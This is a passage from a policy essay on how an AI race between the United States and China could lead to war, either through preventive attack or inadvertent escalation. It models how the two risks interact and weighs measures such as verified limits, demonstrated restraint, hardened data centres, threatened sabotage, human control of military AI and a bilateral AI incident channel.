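- It is 19 per cent if each team ignores the other path and the two are independent. The chance of avoiding both wars is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent.
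- It is 10 per cent if both teams are forecasting the same wars, for instance because each is thinking of sabotage that grows into war.

Partial overlap is more likely than any of these. If 4 percentage points of each estimate came from the same mixed cases, the combined risk would be 10 + 10 − 4, or 16 per cent. The forecaster would have to ask each team what it included to know how much to subtract.

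When the risks are small, adding them gives almost the same total as treating the paths as independent. Two risks of 1 per cent give 2 per cent by addition and 1.99 per cent under independence. Complete overlap halves the total however small the risks are, so identifying the mixed cases matters much more than choosing between the first two formulas.

Forecasters can also count the same danger twice when they use historical evidence. Baum and colleagues place parts of the Cuban missile crisis in both halves of their model, because the United States might have invaded Cuba and because there were false alarms during the crisis. This is reasonable as long as each part has its own probability. It would be a mistake to estimate that the whole crisis had a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war and then use that figure for both deliberate attack and false alarms.

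### How fear changes what an alarm means

In the example so far, the two hazards are separate quantities that a forecaster can add. The best argument against adding them is that fear of a deliberate attack changes how people interpret a warning. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time when there is no attack.

In calm times, the chance that an attack is under way when officers check the system might be 1 in 100,000. Over 10 million checks, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of alarms would therefore signal a real attack.

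If relations are so bad that the chance of attack before the alarm is 1 in 100, then 10,000 checks would include 100 attacks. The system would again detect 99 of them, but it would give only about 10 false alarms. An alarm from the same system would now mean a 91 per cent chance of attack.

In calm times, the officers could reach 91 per cent only if a second, independent system of equal accuracy also gave the alarm. In a crisis, their fear of an attack raises their confidence as much as that second alarm would. According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, American procedures once worked in much this way. The North American Aerospace Defense Command in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and any two of these were enough for high confidence. If intelligence already suggested that the enemy meant to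 attack, a false alarm from one sensor could therefore have been enough.

A warning system's accuracy is easily confused with the chance of an attack. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* describes how, in 1960, an American system detected the rising moon and reported with "99.9% certainty" that the Soviet Union had launched long-range missiles. If the figure meant that the system mistook something harmless for missiles only once in a thousand checks, the real chance of an attack in calm times could still have been about 1 per cent.

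An AI race could raise the starting probability, because a government that thinks a rival may bomb its data centres has more reason to believe a warning of incoming missiles, even if the rival has already decided not to attack. Rendall and colleagues argue that fears of a first strike, even unjustified ones, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Baum and colleagues expect tension to increase all four terms in their equation, because it makes threats, attacks, false beliefs and responses to those beliefs more likely. Each side's fear could then increase the other's, as Schelling described, and raise the danger on both sides.

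Someone could reasonably conclude that a single hazard that rises and falls with tension describes this situation better than two, and it would certainly be better than two hazards wrongly treated as independent. If the risks of preventive war and inadvertent escalation are both concentrated in the same three years, a forecaster who estimates each from a long-term average and then adds them will miss both peaks.

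A further, practical argument for pooling is that people find detailed questions hard to answer consistently. In Williams's survey, 50 of the 151 participants gave at least one forecast that contradicted their other answers or their written reasons. Some thought that a catastrophe would become less likely if an event happened and also less likely if it did not. The survey took many hours, and fewer than 5 per cent of all the forecasts contained such contradictions, but questions about two paths, a mixed class and the links between them would create more opportunities for error. Forecasters may also disagree about how to classify hypothetical wars, since historians cannot agree on which path led to the war of 1914.

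Still, two risks can depend on each other without being the same. Fear changes how officers interpret an alarm, but it does not make a chip fail or the moon look like a missile. Better sensors would reduce false alarms without giving a president any less reason to attack a data centre. A single hazard rate that varied with tension would not capture either fact. The argument supports including the connection in the model much more strongly than it supports giving up separate estimates.

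### Separate hazards with a link between them

A model that allows for all of this needs four terms:

yearly hazard of war = preventive + inadvertent + mixed + other

The inadvertent term is the product of the number of serious errors a year, the chance that leaders use force because of an error, and the chance that the fighting grows into war. The second factor must depend on how much leaders fear an attack, which links the two paths. The mixed term is the chance of serious sabotage in a year multiplied by the chance that it leads to war. Each war should count toward only one term.

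The last term covers wars that begin in some other way, such as an invasion by a government that expects AI to bring a quick victory. RAND researchers described six ways AI could cause a war in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2025, so two paths and a mixed class are unlikely to be a full list.

The ten-year example can include the link and the mixed class. Suppose that in the three dangerous years, fear of a preventive attack doubles the chance that leaders act on a false alarm, which raises the inadvertent hazard from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent. Suppose also that each of those years carries a 2 per cent chance of serious sabotage, which has a 5 per cent chance of leading to war. This adds a mixed hazard of 0.1 per cent a year. Together, these changes raise the ten-year risk, excluding other wars, from 7.9 to 9.8 per cent.

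The link also changes how much a measure reduces the total risk. Suppose that two governments promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that this halves the preventive hazard. If both believe the promise, it might also remove half of the extra fear, and the total risk would fall to 8.0 per cent. If each keeps the promise but does not trust the other to, the fear remains and the risk falls only to 8.8 per cent. When the promise is believed, nearly half of the reduction comes from less frightened officers believing fewer alarms. A model with two unlinked hazards would leave out this part of the reduction, and a model with a single pooled hazard could not show where it came from.

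The link may also work in the other direction. A false alarm that nearly led to war could convince leaders that conflict with the rival was inevitable, which is one of the conditions Burdette and Demelash associate with preventive attack. It could also frighten both governments into talks, as some of Williams's participants expected after an accidental detonation. Because there is so little evidence, a modeller should test both the assumption that a near miss makes preventive war more likely and the assumption that it makes it less likely, and report how much the estimate changes.

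Every input should have a range, as in Barrett's model, and most of the ranges will be wide. The total from such a model may be no more accurate than a good forecaster's single guess. The model's advantage is that new evidence changes only the terms it affects, either directly or through the link between the two risks. For example, news of a rival's progress would change the preventive hazard and, by changing how afraid leaders are, the chance that they believe an alarm.

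A single estimate of the risk of war, combining all causes, is enough when the cause doesn't affect the decision. A city planning shelters, or a government comparing the risk of war with the risk of a pandemic, needs the total. They still have to distinguish wars by size. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that if two nuclear-armed states were already fighting, hundreds of millions of lives could depend on keeping the conflict from becoming nuclear.

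Pooling is also harmless if a policy or a change in the world changes the probability of both paths by the same proportion. A lasting improvement in relations between Washington and Beijing might come close. But to check whether the proportions are the same, a forecaster has to estimate each path at least roughly.

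## Measures that lower one risk and may raise the other

Measures against preventive attack change what a government expects to happen if it waits, or what it could gain by striking. Measures against inadvertent escalation help people catch an error before anyone acts on it. Governments have tried very few measures of either kind on AI, so most of the evidence comes from theory, the history of nuclear weapons, and a few agreements that the United States and China made in autumn 2026.

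### Verified limits on AI development

A limit that both sides can verify would slow the shift in power. In Powell's model, a shift that causes war when it comes in one jump can happen peacefully in four equal steps, so a limit might help even if it only delayed the strongest systems.

The main difficulty is verification. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain that a rival would have to believe both that the AI systems it knows about lack the dangerous capabilities and that there are no others. To rule out hidden systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Developers would also worry that inspectors could learn how to build more capable AI.

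Limits can also fail for political reasons. The 2015 nuclear agreement capped Iran's uranium enrichment and let inspectors verify it, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. A limit on AI development would do little to prevent inadvertent escalation unless it also covered military AI.

### Demonstrated restraint

Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do if it expected to build powerful AI well before anyone else and did not want to give up its lead. Other governments might fear that it would use the lead to threaten their survival, or "trample" them in Patell and Guest's term, and might attack to prevent this. Under a strategy of restraint, the United States would decide not to trample anyone, even if it easily could, and find ways to convince rivals that it won't. The aim is to protect the United States, because a war with a near-equal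 would do it severe harm even if it won.

A promise faces two problems. A penalty for breaking it that looks severe today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The country's intentions may also change, because new leaders take office and the same leaders may want more once they can get it.

Patell and Guest use a simple game to show why some signals would fail. A state sends a signal that lowers its own payoff by m, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the state gains a decisive advantage. It can then exploit that advantage, which is worth V to an aggressive government, or hold back, which is worth 0.

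- If the state pays m only when it breaks its promise, an aggressive government gets V − m by trampling its rival and 0 by holding back. It keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V.
- If the state has already spent m, an aggressive government gets V − m by trampling and −m by holding back. The spending makes no difference to the choice. An aggressive government would also be glad to spend the money, because it needs to avoid an attack until it is strong enough.

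The penalty for breaking a promise is usually a loss of reputation, but V could be enormous. American voters might not punish a president who gained by breaking a promise to a rival, and a dominant state would have less reason to care what other governments thought.

Patell and Guest therefore propose combining several measures. American officials could hold regular talks with their rivals. These would be weak evidence of American aims at any one time but could show whether those aims were changing. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave, and the government could make that text hard to remove. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could take a larger part in decisions to use force and supervise secret weapons programmes more closely.

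They also discuss more speculative mechanisms. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could build "active shields", weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. Or it could install automatic penalties that would lock or destroy important American assets after an American first strike.

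None of this is likely to reassure a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it to trample others. Patell and Guest expect restraint to work better on a rival that has doubts. Suppose the rival thinks being trampled would be five times as bad as war now, so it attacks if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance of being trampled. It sees a 70 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington would use it to trample others. The overall chance of being trampled is 29 per cent, so the rival attacks. If American restraint lowers the last figure to 40 per cent, the overall chance falls just below 20 per cent and the rival waits. A rival that was certain of the first two points would still see a 40 per cent chance and attack.

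The evidence for restraint is mostly theoretical. Patell and Guest cite one survey experiment suggesting that fear of losing face can make assurances credible. They also note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

The speculative mechanisms could make inadvertent escalation more likely. An active shield has to detect whether its owner is under attack, as missile-warning systems do, so a false alarm could unlock it and a clever enemy could keep it locked. With automatic penalties, a false report of an American first strike could shut down American military data centres during a crisis. Leaders who suddenly doubted their own forces might then escalate on purpose, as in CSET's scenario. A simpler rule would avoid some of these problems. Patell and Guest suggest weapons that disable themselves inside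 a rival's territory, because a missile can determine its location much more easily than it can determine who started a war.

### Sharing the benefits

Sharing the benefits of AI makes a rival's future less bleak if it waits instead of attacking. Patell and Guest suggest that American diplomats emphasise uses of AI that would help everyone, such as eradicating diseases. Cheap medicines might reassure a government that mainly feared the bad peace Fearon describes, but not one that feared conquest.

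Sharing chips would be more substantial, but a government has little reason to feel reassured by a supply that its rival can cut off, and recent experience is discouraging. The H200 is the most advanced AI chip that China can buy from Nvidia under licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders while it tried to build its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same week, Washington tightened China's access to better chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

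Chips can also run military AI. Sharing them might therefore make a preventive war less likely while helping the recipient build the fast targeting systems that worry Johnson. Sharing medicines or money carries less of this risk, although money can buy weapons.

### Hardening and dispersing data centres

A government is less likely to bomb a programme if it doubts that a strike would stop it. In the worked decision, the alarmed government thought a strike had an 80 per cent chance of success. It would hold back if the programme's owner could lower that estimate to below 30 per cent by spreading the programme over more sites, protecting them and keeping copies of its software elsewhere.

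In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a US strategy based on resilience, modeled on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards. It does not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

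Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, reaches a similar position in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could on Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all make its infrastructure and society resilient. He assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment offers one side total dominance. He concedes that leaders might think otherwise, and that a single dramatic threshold could change the situation.

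Resilience also reduces the risk from errors. A government that finds strange code in one data centre has time to investigate if ten others are still working, just as a government with missile submarines has time to question a radar signal.

The danger is greatest during construction. A rival that sees work begin on bunkers may conclude that it has two years left in which a strike would succeed. Programmes to counter enemy AI could also look offensive, since a weapon that disables a rival's drones in defence could disable them ahead of an attack. A supporter of AGI Rideout could reply that these risks are a reason to start early, when few leaders believe that AGI is close and a rival has little motive to strike.

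### Human control of military decisions

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it.

President Trump and Xi went further two years later, at least by the American account. After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese account is milder. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency, Xinhua, as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", which could apply to civilian as well as military AI.

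According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. They still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. A nuclear launch would surely count, so the new understanding covers the subject of the 2024 statement if both governments keep to it. Trump, Xi and President Putin also issued a written declaration that day. In it, they repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no timetable for it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Croucher (2026) does not include AI among the subjects listed from the text in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*.

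Requiring human control rules out a launch that no person has ordered, but not one that a person orders on false information. A frightened government could even meet the requirement by authorising local commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, which would keep humans in control but make a mistaken launch more likely. The word "major" may also exclude drones and automatic cyber responses from the requirement.

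### Tracing intelligence and testing systems

A government can trace the sources of AI-assisted intelligence without anyone else's agreement. Each report would mark the claims that a model produced and link them to the original intercepts or documents. Such labels might have exposed the error about the Chinese ship sooner, though not the one at Minab. But tracing takes time, and officers who learn to distrust anything labelled as AI might ignore a true warning.

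Tracing could reduce the risk of preventive war by exposing a weak estimate of a rival's progress before it reached a president. It could equally raise that risk by confirming a sound estimate, since a leader who was hesitating because the intelligence looked weak might attack once analysts had documented every step.

Sputnik, a Russian state news service, reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent expects the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of AI. Pre-release tests could make a commercial AI agent less likely to break into a foreign network. They would not show how a missile-warning system behaves when an enemy tries to deceive it, and neither government will want to show the other its results from tests of that kind. The two governments could share methods for testing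 warning systems while keeping the results to themselves.

Better testing of targeting systems makes errors less likely, which lowers the risk of inadvertent escalation. But it also makes a planned attack on a rival's data centres more likely to succeed, which may raise the risk of preventive war. Advocates of testing seldom consider this second effect.

### Longer decision time and hotlines

Longer decision time can be safe or risky, depending on how a government gains it. Missile submarines provide it without weakening deterrence. Taking exposed land-based missiles off alert also gives leaders more time, but it makes a surprise attack more rewarding. In the worked decision, even the cautious government attacks if it estimates the chance of nuclear retaliation at below 2 per cent. A promise to wait could therefore encourage an attacker who wrongly takes it as a sign that retaliation is unlikely.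 The counterargument is that an attacker has no reason to think this if the defender's forces can survive the attack, because waiting then delays retaliation without making it less likely.

Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, summarising the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing suspended its hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they have had limited contact through it since. If one side suspends a hotline when relations deteriorate, officers cannot use it when they are most likely to believe a false alarm.

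Defence officials from both countries held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication and prevention on 2 and 3 November 2026 and are preparing a memorandum on the subject. The Pentagon gave no details of specific agreements.

### The AI incident channel

The channel announced in September 2026 is the only measure here that both governments designed specifically for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two official texts. Washington's text refers to a channel for "SI incidents" (short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term), while Beijing's refers to a channel for "AI incidents". Both texts also announce a wider dialogue on risks and benefits.

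Neither short text defines "incident". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be on each end of the hotline. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who considers a hotline a step in the right direction but warns that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

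In November Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, and by the end of the Shenzhen summit there was no public report that it was operating. The channel can help prevent inadvertent escalation, because a quick warning about a stray agent could reach investigators before they concluded that the cause was sabotage. It does little to prevent a chosen attack, because an attacker like the president in the opening example would not use it to give warning before her missiles landed.

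### Sabotage that deters and sabotage that alarms

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes MAIM, which may discourage bids for AI dominance. But a state that wants to be able to ruin a training run at short notice probably needs access to the data centre's networks long beforehand. Even if the threat works perfectly and is never carried out, the state must still break into some networks, and the other side may discover any of these intrusions.

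Something similar may already exist. Patell and Guest mention Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that US agencies found inside American infrastructure, as a possible way to cut power to military data centres.

In the ten-year example, if MAIM halved the preventive hazard in each of the dangerous years, it would remove 0.25 percentage points of risk a year. If serious sabotage has a 5 per cent chance of leading to war, a rise in the yearly chance of such sabotage from 2 to 7 per cent would cancel that reduction.

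*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) had already criticised MAIM, and Mazarr recalls its main objections in his later essay. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify an attack, because no obvious threshold marks when a project has become dangerous. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. Mazarr adds that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, since nuclear deterrence rested on the ability to retaliate after an attack, not on a standing threat to strike first.

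MAIM's defenders reply that states will sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone approves, so it is safer for each side to know in advance what would provoke the other. They also doubt that the alternative can work. Patell and Guest quote Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja as claiming that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them", and object that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether a state could deliberately build that trust.

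Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets is a strong objection to threatening missile strikes. It is weaker against a cyberattack on one training run, the kind of sabotage MAIM's supporters find most plausible. His point about misperception applies most strongly to such cyberattacks, because the victim of a covert operation has to guess its purpose.

MAIM could also make the incident channel less useful. A state that had planted malicious code could report it as a stray commercial agent, and the other state would know that such a report might be false. Each government has less reason to believe the other's denials as they threaten sabotage more openly.

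### Openness, secrecy and the size of a lead

A government that reveals more about its AI may reassure a rival or convince it that it has little time left to act. Patell and Guest acknowledge that their own proposals carry this risk. If the Pentagon announced closer supervision of secret weapons derived from AI, rivals might learn mainly that such weapons were coming. In the example of the doubtful rival, suppose the announcement lowered its estimate of the chance that Washington would trample it from 60 to 40 per cent, but raised its estimate of the chance that the United States would gain a decisive advantage from 70 to 90 per cent. The overall chance would be 25 per cent, and the rival would still attack.

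They reply that new oversight rules are weak evidence that a state has a decisive advantage rather than an ordinary new weapon, so the rules should usually reassure a rival more than they alarm it. This depends on what the rival already knows. If its spies have already reported the programme, announcing the rules adds little to its fear.

Secrecy may delay the moment when a rival becomes afraid, but a shift in power that the rival discovers late looks like a single jump, the most dangerous kind of shift in Powell's model. Secrecy also leads analysts to guess about what they cannot see. Under Mazarr's plan, the United States would conceal parts of its AI infrastructure while trying to learn as much as possible about China's. If China did the same and both succeeded in hiding, neither could know much about the other. Hidden data centres would also make limits on AI development almost impossible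 to verify.

A defender of concealment could answer that survival requires hiding only the locations of back-up sites and copies. A government could still be open about what its models can do and how it intends to use them. This seems to me the best compromise available, although a rival would have to believe that the hidden sites contained no better models than the ones the government had disclosed.

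The size of the lead creates a related conflict. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes extending America's AI lead over China, which would allow more time to manage risks and give Washington more influence in negotiations. The list's other recommendations, such as technology for verifying agreements, greater resilience and diplomacy, may well be low-regret, but a longer lead is different because a Chinese government that feared American dominance would see the shift in power it feared growing. Mazarr's more modest aim of not falling decisively behind avoids some of this problem.

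### A leader who has decided to attack

Requiring a human decision would not restrain the president in the opening example, who took a week to decide. Defenders of human control can fairly reply that nobody proposed it as a remedy for preventive war. Other rules could slow such a leader. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress require consultation before the United States uses force against a foreign state, and tighten the exceptions that allow presidents to conceal covert operations from most members of Congress.

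Such a law might not cover a strike on data centres, depending on its wording. An unsuccessful 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. A strike by autonomous weapons could be over in an hour and involve no troops in combat. Presidents also interpret such laws in their own favour. The Trump administration argued that it did not need Congress's approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran, though some members disagreed.

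Consultation could also create a risk of inadvertent escalation. News that Congress was debating a strike might leak, and a rival might put its forces on alert or fire first, even if the debate was about a distant contingency. Closed hearings would reduce that danger, but they would make the restraint harder for the rival to see and therefore weaker as a signal.

### Measures that could help on both paths

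Nuclear forces that can survive a surprise attack are the strongest candidate for lowering both risks. They reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation by giving leaders time to question a warning, and they reduce the risk of preventive war by making a rival's lead in AI less likely to end in conquest. Resilient data centres have a similar effect on both risks once they are complete.

Governments could also agree to keep out of the networks that control nuclear weapons and warn of attack. Even two governments that continued to spy on each other's data centres could accept this, since neither gains much from an intrusion that its rival may mistake for the start of a war. The agreement would make sabotage less likely to turn into war, though it would not stop the sabotage itself. It would be difficult to verify, and some military networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

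Judging any of these measures by whether war breaks out would take far too long. Halving a 1 per cent annual risk of war raises the chance of ten peaceful years only from about 90 to 95 per cent. Investigators would need to observe earlier steps towards war, such as those in the table.

| Measure | Preventive attack | Inadvertent escalation | What would show it working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified limits | Lowers the risk if both sides trust the checks | Little effect | Inspectors find a planted violation in a trial |
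| Demonstrated restraint | Lowers it for a rival with doubts; may reveal that dangerous AI is close | Automatic versions may raise it | The rival's own assessments give less weight to an American attack |
| Sharing benefits | Lowers fear of a bad peace | Chips may speed up military AI | The rival accepts a share and spends less on catching up |
| Hardened, dispersed data centres | Lowers it once complete; may raise it during construction | Gives leaders time to investigate | Training resumes quickly after a simulated attack |
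| Threatened sabotage | May deter a bid for dominance | Raises it through intrusions | A state slows a project because of the threat, and intrusions do not increase |
| Human control | Almost no effect | Prevents unordered launches | Officers reject false warnings in exercises |
| Traced intelligence | Exposes weak estimates and confirms strong ones | Lowers it | Reviewers catch more planted errors without rejecting more true reports |
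| Testing | May make an attack more likely to succeed | Lowers it | Error rates stay low when testers try to deceive the system |
| Survivable nuclear forces | Lowers fear of conquest | Lengthens decision time | Leaders wait for confirmation in exercises |
| Incident channel | Little effect | Lowers it if each side believes the other | Investigators change their assessment after an exchange of evidence |

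Some of these observations are feasible. Washington and Beijing could rehearse an incident with a harmless AI agent, time the first reply and see whether anyone on the other side believes the company's logs. Evidence about restraint is harder to get because rivals do not publish their assessments. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Researchers could read the same kind of literature to see whether Chinese officers notice American promises and take them seriously.

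The incident channel may provide the earliest test. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Publishing a definition of "incident" and naming an office in each government to run the channel would be modest progress. Keeping the channel open through the next dispute over Taiwan would be much more significant.
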